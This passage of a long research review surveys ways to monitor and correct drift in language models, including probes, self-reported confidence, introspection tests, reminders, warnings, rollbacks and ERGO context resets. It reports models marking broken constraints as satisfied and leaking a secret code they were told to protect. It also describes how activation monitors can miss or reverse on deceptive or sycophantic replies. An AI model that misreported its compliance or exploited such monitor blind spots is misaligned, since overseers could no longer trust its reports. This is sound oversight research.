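A probe can do well on its own test data by learning something incidental, such as a topic or a style of prompt. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested probes on five collections of deceptive replies and five of sycophantic ones in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* Probes trained on one collection often did badly on another. The sycophancy collections formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, so a monitor trained on one kind of sycophancy could miss another.

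To improve transfer, Mahadik and Skapars first had the model play characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. They found the three main directions along which these characters differed, and trained the probes only on an activation's position along those directions. This improved accuracy on most unfamiliar collections but sometimes lowered it on the collection used for training. Both models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

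A larger and less obvious problem is that the axis differs between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Two separate English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 across the other 30 languages, and was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Part of the Swahili gap is noise, since two Swahili versions had a similarity of only 0.886 to each other. All the prompts were unchecked machine translations.

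The threshold transferred even less well than the direction. On the English axis, the model's default persona fell below the English capping limit in all 30 other languages. A monitor that used this limit as its alarm threshold would flag a typical reply in any of those languages as a change of persona, even without drift. The monitor would need a separate normal range for each language, or it could compare each conversation with that conversation's opening turns.

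Each new model needs its own direction because its activations are laid out differently. The method for finding the direction seems to carry over, since the main direction ordered the roles very similarly in all three models that Lu and colleagues tested. However, none of the three was a leading commercial model, and the researchers ran Qwen with its extended reasoning switched off. They also doubt that a straight line fully describes a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the assistant persona.

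Even an update to the same model can make a probe less reliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two small models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory, seldom mattered. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases. Across all updates, drops of that size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that detect refusals.

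The information usually survived in the activations but had moved to a different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labelled examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also found that, after training that deliberately used a probe's output as a target, a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless text almost as well as before. Stale probes are therefore more a maintenance problem than a fundamental one, provided that someone rechecks them after each update.

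### Directions that change their meaning mid-conversation

Rechecking between versions doesn't help if a direction changes its meaning within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They made sure it still worked when they told the model to answer everything the wrong way round. Then they replayed a conversation in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

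The direction still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's own subject, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The accuracy of the model's replies to questions about chakras also fell, from 78% to 0%. A monitor that relied on this direction to detect falsehoods would have approved the false claims when the conversation had drifted furthest.

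Gemma had not written the replayed conversation, but a similar reversal occurred when it wrote the assistant's replies itself in a conversation about its own consciousness. A story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations adapt to whatever role the model is playing. Smaller versions of Gemma changed less, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

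Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so an automatic correction that helps at one point might do harm at another. The Assistant Axis may be more stable than the direction for factual answers. Capping activations along it still improved replies late in the conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed, which would be unlikely if the axis had reversed by then. But they replayed only a handful of selected conversations, and a monitor's signal would have to keep the same meaning in any conversation.

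## Can a model notice its own failures while it is answering?

Asking the model how it is doing avoids the problem of finding a direction that keeps its meaning, and can be done with hosted models too. The software can have the model state its confidence as it answers (in-situ confidence) and intervene when the figure falls. Some agents that reason step by step already use such figures to decide whether to continue, backtrack or abandon a line of reasoning. This only works if confidence falls when something goes wrong, and in the most direct test so far it barely changed.

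### Confidence at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, the model wrote two percentages: its confidence in that step and its confidence in all the steps so far. Theron collected 15,200 attempts and kept those on problems that a model solved only some of the time, so that a failure couldn't just mean the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the correct solution but not the percentages, then located the first wrong step. On a benchmark with known errors, it picked the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

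This produced 2,017 errors. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of correct steps in the same position, so even a drop of this size was weak evidence of an error.

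Theron also calculated an AUC for how well low confidence identified wrong steps. Among steps in the same position, it was 0.500 to 0.561, at or barely above chance. Position has to be controlled for because Theron counts every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more often labelled wrong. A program that ignored the confidence percentages and only counted steps scored 0.69 to 0.74.

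The two percentages were also inconsistent with each other. The models gave nearly the same figure for the whole solution as for the latest step. But if each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

### Inserting doubt

To test whether a model that never reports doubt can still respond to it, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with 10% than with 95%. In three of the four models, the gain was larger when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if the figure fell below 50%.

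The same 10% after a correct step led models to discard sound reasoning. These are the gains and losses in percentage points:

| Model | Told to re-examine | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a right step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
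| Mistral 7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 14.7B | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 14.7B | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The last column gives the precision an alarm needs before inserting doubt does more good than harm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If it is π, the average change in accuracy per alarm is π × gain − (1 − π) × loss. This is zero when

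π = loss / (gain + loss).

For Llama with the extra instruction, the threshold is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%, so an alarm that is wrong half the time would make Llama worse. Phi-4's threshold of 20.5% is uncertain because only 25 problems were of suitable difficulty and the loss wasn't statistically significant.

The thresholds may also be too low in some cases. Theron measured gains against an inserted figure of 95%, but a real system would normally keep the model's own figure. Without the extra instruction, Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors with its own figures and 10.6% with the inserted 95%. The gain over its own figures is 7.4 points, which would raise the break-even precision from 56% to about 64% if the loss stayed the same.

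Llama's own confidence would fall well short of that. Suppose a program treated every 10-point drop in confidence as an alarm, and there were five correct steps for each first error. Only about 30% of the alarms would be correct, and more than 90% of the errors would trigger no alarm. False alarms also accumulate over a long solution, which the formula for a single alarm doesn't account for.

Llama's response to the inserted doubt shows that it did little checking. With the extra instruction, it went back over its work in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one, so it reacted to the inserted number whether or not the step was correct. The models also had trouble correcting errors. Even when Theron inserted a plain statement that the step contained an error, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations.

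### The same model, asked separately

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) found a far better monitor in a model that was failing badly at handling conflicting instructions. Gemma-4-31B had a standing instruction to respond only in English. After some ordinary turns on other subjects, the user asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. The standing instruction outranked the user's request in this test, so a reply in French counted as a failure. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one ordinary turn and never after eight.

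But when a separate prompt asked whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, Gemma answered correctly almost every time, even after eight turns. It was about as good at recognising that a finished reply in French broke the rule. Gemma could still access the instruction, but the instruction had stopped affecting its reply. This is one example of a wider gap between recalling a constraint and obeying it.

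Longer reasoning doesn't always close this gap. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's safety tests, a model's standing instructions contained a secret code that it was not allowed to reveal. When the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the secret code must not appear, then included it in the reply.

### Checking the request or the draft

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, neither of which needs extra training. The parallel input monitor runs the same model a second time on the same context while the main reply is being generated, and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the unfinished reply, adds a warning to the context and starts again. The sequential output monitor runs after a draft is complete. It prompts the model to check whether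 the draft breaks an instruction and, if it does, to rewrite it.

Checking the draft was the more effective method for rules about wording and format, removing 81 to 99% of failures across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder to follow the higher-priority instruction, without any detection, also removed many of these failures, so the monitors account for only part of the reduction.

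On requests with no conflict, the parallel monitor raised Gemma's median response time from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds (17%). Checking the draft raised it to 69.4 seconds (48%). Neither figure includes a restart or a rewrite, so users would wait longer whenever a monitor triggered one.

The monitors were less dependable in other models. Gemma's parallel monitor detected 99.6% of the conflicts over wording and format, and gave needless warnings on 0.2% of compatible requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 98.2% and 12.2%. In the safety tests, Claude's review of its drafts detected 73.5% of the conflicting requests and gave needless warnings on 20.8% of the compatible ones. The review also accepted many refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

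Detecting a failure didn't always lead to correcting it. When an attacking program revised its messages after each failed attempt, the parallel monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, but it had raised an alarm in nearly all the attacks that still succeeded.

This kind of check could probably have caught the ham terrine in the retirement lunch conversation, since the draft contradicts an earlier, plain statement that a guest eats no meat. But the prompt would need changing, because Kariyappa and Suh's ranking puts the conversation history below the user's latest message, so a request for cold dishes would outrank that statement.

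### Why both results can hold

Theron's models had to rate a step numerically in the middle of a solution, straight after writing it, whereas Gemma received a new question that told it what to look for. Neither study directly tested whether models can check their work only when they are not still writing it. Theron proposes a control, showing a model its own unfinished solution in a new prompt, but did not run it. Kariyappa and Suh never asked for a confidence rating during the reply.

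The tasks differ at least as much as the timing. Detecting the language conflict requires comparing a request with a written rule, whereas detecting a mistake in algebra requires redoing some of the algebra, which is the skill that has just failed. The models also differ. Theron's were small and had no training in extended reasoning, so his results may not apply to current leading models. His explanation that a model becomes committed to what it has just written may not apply to them either, and he offers it as one possibility among several.

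Separate checks also miss some kinds of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for flaws planted in chains of reasoning. They caught every contradiction and 95.6% of the invented facts, but only 28.4% of the omissions, because a missing premise leaves no text to flag. A separate check therefore has a good chance of catching a shopping list for six when there are twelve guests, but would find it harder to detect that the list left out the vegetarian main course.

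Some evidence suggests that reconsidering an answer helps with reasoning as well as with rules. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models reconsidered their finished answers. On a test with definite answers, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. On ratings of film reviews, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

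Accuracy fell slightly even on the test with definite answers. One model scored 75.0% before reconsidering and 74.1% after. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gets 750 of 1,000 answers right, then changes 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 75 of each. If every changed right answer becomes wrong and a third of the changed wrong ones become right, the model loses 75 correct answers and gains 25. Theron's break-even formula describes the same trade-off. A model that can detect errors can still lose accuracy by revising its answers if its repairs often fail and most of its original answers were right.

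### Whether self-reports follow correctness

Clinical psychologists use questionnaires with built-in scales that detect careless or distorted answering, and they check these scales before interpreting the other results. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) applied this idea to 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered 524 questions. After each answer, it chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

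Cacioli judged a model's reports invalid if, for example, it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed this test: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Among the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and its being right averaged 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The correlation was statistically significant in 14 of them, so these reports contain information. However, the test is easy to pass, since a simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random did so.

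DeepSeek-R1 was the strangest case, withdrawing 94.6% of its correct answers but only about 8% of its wrong ones, and it kept betting that the answers it withdrew were correct. Cacioli reports that R1 contradicted itself in this way on 32.6% of all questions, compared with at most 0.6% for any other model. But the counts behind that figure cover only 248 of the 524 questions. R1 withdrew an answer and bet on it in 171 of those 248, or 69%.

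Cacioli groups R1 with models whose reports carry little or no information, but R1's correlation was −0.80, far stronger than the typical 0.18. Reversing R1's choices would have produced an excellent monitor. A reversal this consistent may mean that the model misread the options or that the software recorded them wrongly, and both possibilities are worth checking before drawing conclusions about self-knowledge.

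More capable models weren't necessarily better at withdrawing wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew about half of its wrong answers, while the more accurate Claude Opus 4.6 withdrew 12%. Question format also mattered. In one set, models first chose whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. Several models that had withdrawn many wrong answers elsewhere withdrew none here, and 12 of the 20 models had profiles that were inconsistent with those from the other sets. A developer would therefore need to validate self-reports for each model in the exact format the monitor will use.

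### Detecting a planted concept

A model's report would be especially valuable if it drew on information that the transcript doesn't contain. Researchers call this privileged access. Without it, any other capable model could monitor the conversation just as well by reading it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models lacked privileged access. Researchers had models write a sentence and then report the setting that controls randomness in their word choice. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models generally reported a high setting regardless of the actual one, and a different model could have inferred the same thing from the text.

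Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's access to its internal states more strictly. He made a vector for a word such as "bread", much as researchers make persona vectors, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. Nothing in the text revealed the word. At the best layer and strength, in about 20% of trials, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection before the word appeared in its reply and then named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models he tested never reported one.

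The detection rate is low and the false-alarm rate is very low, but this result depends on telling the model what might happen. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested the model had identified the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Monitoring a conversation would usually be harder, because nobody can tell the model in advance which failure to expect.

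*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later found similar behaviour in two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of intelligible replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model could apparently detect that something was wrong but not identify it, so it guessed a common word. Some of the detections may not be genuine. At one of the better settings, injection also led Qwen to report in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

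Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts, and still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given prompt manipulation as a third answer. The models' reports could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

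A general irregularity detector could still be useful for monitoring, which doesn't require identifying the source of a problem. But it is poorly suited to detecting gradual drift, because each turn may look normal on its own.

### Reporting and controlling activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave a model feedback on its own activations. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along a chosen direction. After seeing enough labelled examples, the model could predict the label of a new sentence. It did best with directions that had a clear meaning, such as moral versus immoral, and could report only a small part of what its activations contained.

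Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation. A classifier given only the input words, before the network processed them, predicted labels of this kind as well as the model did. When they chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They found something similar for *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which reported that models could often identify whether a memorised fact or a contradicting statement in the context dominated internally. A classifier given only the names involved did at least as well.

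Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could shift their activations on request, but their models could do this just by writing a different sentence. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and gave it a score after each turn based on its activations. In the main sentiment test, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

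The stricter injection experiments provide stronger evidence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, disturbed the activations at different positions, and identified internal components that influence whether and where the model reports a disturbance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

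### What the network registers and the reply denies

Part of the unreliability seems to arise because a model can detect a change in its internal state without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model almost always denied the injection, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

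Training seems to have taught models to deny that they notice injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, before any training as an assistant, claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model with public checkpoints, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. Developers with access to the network may therefore get better results from reading its middle layers than from asking the model. Without that access, a small change to the prompt could make a large difference to what the model reports.

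One experiment in Lindsey's work comes closer to showing a model noticing its own mistake. The researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to compare what it wrote with what its earlier activations were preparing. That comparison could catch an isolated slip but probably not gradual drift. When the lunch model suggested a ham terrine, its earlier activations had presumably been preparing that suggestion, so the model would have accepted it as intended.

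## What should the system do when the signal changes?

Detecting a slip doesn't correct it. If a monitor had flagged the ham terrine in the retirement lunch conversation, the software would still have needed a rule for what to do next. These are the main options, from the least disruptive to the most:

| Action | What it does | In the lunch conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Repeats the goal or the instructions in the context | "Twelve guests, £300, one eats no meat" |
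| Warn | Names the rule that a reply has broken | "The terrine contains ham" |
| Ask | Puts a question to the user before continuing | "Does the £300 include drinks?" |
| Rewrite | Replaces one faulty reply or step | A new shopping list, for twelve |
| Reset | Replaces the full history with a rewritten summary of the user's requests | A fresh plan from one combined request |
| Hand over or stop | Passes the task to a person or another model, or ends it | A message that someone should check the plan |

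Checking a draft is a form of rewriting done before the user sees the reply. Capping activations changes the model's computation but not the context.

The work on bi-predictability leaves open what the system should do. For simulated robots, Hafez and colleagues suggested filtering the system's observations when forward uncertainty has changed most, and damping its actions when backward uncertainty has changed most. They tested neither this controller nor their earlier design, and wrote: "The interface is defined; the control law is not." The suggestion would also have worked badly in their dialogue experiment, because the teachers' scripted interruptions raised backward uncertainty. The controller would have held back the student's replies even though the teachers had caused the disruption.

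### Reminders and the level where drift settles

A reminder of the goal adds a few lines to the context and removes nothing. Dongre and colleagues tested reminders in simulated customer-service conversations where the model under test played the customer. They measured drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1. Repeating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6 to 12%. An LLM judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The reminders came at fixed turns regardless of divergence, so the experiment did not test using a signal to trigger them.

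Dongre and colleagues explain their results with an equilibrium model. When divergence is high, something tends to pull it back, so it settles around a steady level, and reminders lower that level. To test this, they fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise,

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by falls. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which is the estimated settling level. The data came from a second task, in which models rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user's requests conflicted more and more with the original rules. For Llama 3.1 8B, D* was 29.202/1.432 = 20.4 without reminders and 42.927/2.444 = 17.6 with them.

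A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force, because pure noise produces one too. Suppose the signal at each turn is a die roll. The average roll is 3.5, so the roll after a 6 is on average 2.5 lower, and the roll after a 1 is on average 2.5 higher. The slope of the change against the current roll is exactly −1, although nothing pulls the die back towards the middle. The same holds for any series of independent values with a fixed average and spread, and the correlation between each value and the change that follows it is then −1/√2, or about −0.71.

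Three of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues fitted are close to −1, at −0.957, −1.007 and −1.049. In two of those three cases, the line explains 49.4% of the variation, close to the 50% that pure noise would give. They also cite rank correlations below −0.7 as a sign of restoring forces, but noise also gives about −0.7, and two of their six correlations are weaker than that. Each line seems to be fitted to only seven points, the changes between eight turns. The results do suggest that divergence didn't build up over those eight turns, but that can happen without a restoring force.

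The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is especially doubtful because, under the fitted equation, the divergence would never settle at 17.6. Each turn multiplies the distance from the settling level by 1 plus the slope. The slope is −2.444, so the multiplier is −1.444, and a divergence that starts 1 above the level goes to 1.4 below it, then 2.1 above it, and keeps swinging wider. For the larger Llama model, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The judge's higher ratings in the customer-service conversations are better evidence that reminders help.

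### Warnings about broken rules

Reminding a model of a rule may not help if it can already restate the rule correctly. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. A scripted user then pressed for changes over six turns, such as a more novel proposal. One brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and repeated the error to the end, each time marking the constraint as satisfied. When asked in a separate prompt after the fifth turn to restate the constraints, it correctly wrote 10,000.

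Kruthof counted a run as a knowing violation if the model could restate the constraints but an LLM judge found that its final proposal stretched or broke at least one. He then tried two corrections. In one, the model had to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4. In the other, a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked each of the first five proposals and, when it found a clear violation, inserted a warning that named the constraint. These are the shares of runs with a knowing violation, in per cent:

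| Model | No correction | Reflection on the brief | Warnings from a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 92.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 36.0 | 57.9 |

The warnings had a detectable effect only on Flash-Lite, but they may also have helped the other three models. Kruthof ran each brief only once with warnings, on different dates from the runs without them, and for Qwen the plausible effects range from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 21. The yes-or-no measure also misses partial improvements. Sonnet's average score for keeping to the constraints rose from 2.42 to 2.89 out of 4, but nearly all of its runs still counted as violations.

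Qwen improved most with reflection and Flash-Lite with warnings. If that difference is real, developers would need to test corrections on each model separately, as they do with signals. After the monitor named a constraint in a warning, it named the same one again at its next intervention 65% of the time, either because the violation remained or because the monitor repeated its own mistake.

A correction also has to come early. In 72% of the uncorrected runs that a separate AI auditor classified as drifting, the auditor placed the first sign of trouble at turn 2 or earlier. A monitor that needs 30 turns to establish a baseline, as in Hafez and colleagues' dialogue experiment, would not have been ready before these conversations ended.

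### When to ask the user

Reminders and warnings can only repeat information the system already has. In Laban and colleagues' tests with split instructions, the models often lacked a necessary fact and guessed it. Asking the user might have prevented the error. But each question takes up the user's time, so the system needs a way to decide whether it is worth asking.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, use entropy to make that decision. Their system, CUP, tries to identify which of 300 items, such as films or beauty products, a user has in mind. It gives each item a probability, based at first on how closely the item's description matches the conversation, and calculates the entropy of those probabilities. A question's expected information gain is

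EIG = H(b) − Σ p(o) H(b|o),

where b is the current set of probabilities and o stands for each possible answer. Suppose the lunch system thinks four menus are equally likely to suit the user, which is 2 bits of entropy. A question that separates them two and two leaves 1 bit whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one menu from the other three leaves nothing a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, so it gains only 0.81 bits on average. A question whose answer is already certain gains nothing.

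CUP chooses a question by simulating several turns ahead, rather than simply picking the one with the highest immediate gain. It penalises every extra turn and any wrong suggestion. It normally makes a suggestion once one item has a probability of at least 0.8 and the entropy is below half its maximum. With five or more items left, the first condition guarantees the second, so entropy matters mainly for choosing the question.

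With three small models, CUP found the right item in 82 to 93% of conversations, compared with 56 to 78% for the best competing method. Ling and colleagues also tested CUP with parts removed. With Qwen3-4B, the success rate was 51 to 57% when the system chose actions at random, 65 to 77% when it chose the question with the highest immediate gain, and 73 to 82% when it planned ahead without information gain. The full system reached 82 to 90%, so planning ahead seems to matter somewhat more than the uncertainty signal, though the system needs both to reach its full success rate.

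These conversations were much more controlled than real ones. The right item was always on the list, another small model played the user, and the system had at most five turns. The entropy also measured uncertainty about what the user wanted, not drift. If a model planning a lunch had confidently switched to six guests, its entropy would have been low and would not have prompted it to ask how many were coming.

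### Going back one step

If the necessary fact is already on record, the software can return to the point just before the error and run that part again. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this with agents that use tools to collect figures and report a total. A program recalculated each total from the agent's tool results and checked whether the agent had made every necessary call. When a check failed, the software went back to the agent's last fact-gathering step and continued from there.

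Rerunning the step without a hint recovered 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. Giving it the details of the error recovered only 36%, even though those details included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. The difference between 45% and 36% may be due to chance, but giving the agent the answer brought no visible benefit. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

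This worked so well partly because the checks never flagged a correct run, so the repairs couldn't spoil one. Theron's break-even formula shows how quickly that advantage can disappear when the alarm is less precise. But checks this exact are only possible when a program can recompute the answer. For the lunch, a program could have added up the prices on the shopping list and compared the total with £300, but it couldn't have detected in the same way that a reply about household budgets had missed the point.

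*Sentry* (2026) describes a system that also repairs agents' mistakes and checks whether the repairs worked. It has the agent correct an invalid command immediately. For subtler problems, such as stalled progress or unsupported claims, it offers guidance from a stored playbook and looks for signs of recovery over later steps. It adds guidance to the playbook only if that guidance led to a recovery. When the system detects no failure, it does not intervene.

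### ERGO, a complete loop

Going back one step helps little if the errors are spread over the whole history. A context reset removes that history. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that automatically determines when to reset and includes all four steps of regulation.

The signal is the model's uncertainty about its next token. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. ERGO calculates the entropy of those probabilities at each position and averages it over the whole reply. If this average exceeds the previous reply's by more than a set threshold, ERGO resets the conversation. The threshold for GPT-4o was 0.3, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.65 would trigger a reset.

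To reset the conversation, ERGO has the model rewrite all the user's messages so far into a single request. A new instance of the model answers that request without seeing the earlier conversation. The conversation then continues from the rewritten request and the new answer.

Khalid and colleagues set each model's threshold using about 80 turns from arithmetic problems split across a conversation. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems when it gets the whole instruction at once, so they set its threshold at the 90th percentile of the rises in entropy. Stronger models therefore get fewer resets, which seems reasonable. But there is no obvious reason why the share of turns that need a reset should match the share of problems a model gets wrong.

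ERGO was tested on five models and five of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Compared with ordinary split conversations, average performance rose by 56.6% (from about 43 to 67 out of 100), aptitude rose by 24.7%, and unreliability fell by 35.3%. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.8, close to the 73.8 it scored with complete instructions. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn gave only 54.0.

### How much of the gain came from the resets

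Khalid and colleagues took their scores for ordinary split conversations from Laban and colleagues instead of running those conversations themselves. Their estimate of ERGO's effect therefore includes the effect of any other difference between the two experiments, such as the sample of problems or the behaviour of the simulated user.

The number of resets suggests that such differences were large. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces of instruction, and an instruction had about six pieces, so no more than about 12% of its conversations can have included a reset. Even if every one of those resets had turned a complete failure into a complete success, the average score would have risen by only 12 points. The task scores show a rise of 23. The same problem affects the other two OpenAI models:

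| Model | Most that resets could add (points) | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 28 |

A substantial part of the improvement in these models must therefore have another cause. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B had about one reset per conversation, so the resets could account for their whole gain.

The fall in unreliability may also be due to the number of runs. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and Khalid and colleagues only three, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores tends to be smaller with fewer runs. For a problem that a model solves half the time, the expected gap is 98 points with ten runs and 60 with three, using the usual interpolation between scores. That 39% fall, with no change in the model, is slightly larger than the 35.3% fall attributed to ERGO. Fewer runs also tend to lower the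 aptitude score, so ERGO's gain in aptitude may be understated.

A fairer test of the signal compared ERGO's entropy-triggered resets with resets at random turns and resets after every five pieces. It used only Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions from each of three tasks. On the database task, ERGO gained 40.0 points with 96 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 26.1 points with 44. ERGO reset more than twice as often, so its larger gain may owe more to the number of resets than to their timing. On the task of writing commands to other software, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, fewer than either alternative, while the fixed schedule gained 8.5 points and random resets 4.5. This is better evidence for the signal, but the 4-point lead over the fixed schedule amounts to two questions in 50. Giving the random condition as many resets as ERGO in each task would have separated the effect of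 timing from the effect of number.

All five models are well behind current ones, and the entropies for OpenAI's models were approximate because its interface supplied probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Khalid and colleagues did rule out changes in reply length as the explanation for changes in entropy, since the correlation between the two in Phi-4 was only −0.08. But entropy can also rise because the user has asked a more open question, such as what to say in a toast, and it may not rise when a model is confidently wrong about a fact, such as the number of guests.

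### What a reset throws away

ERGO rewrites only the user's messages. In the lunch conversation, this would keep the twelve guests, the £300 and the guest who eats no meat. It would remove the ham terrine, but also the menus the model had suggested. If the woman had chosen a menu by writing just "The second one, please", the rewritten request would refer to a menu that was no longer in the conversation. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, resets can lose important context in open-ended conversations.

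*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls such messages referential and shows how much they matter. The split instructions contain almost none, because the user's messages together state the whole task, and dropping every assistant reply works very well there. In a customer-support test where the results of the assistant's actions appeared only in its own turns, dropping those turns reduced the success rate to zero for every model.

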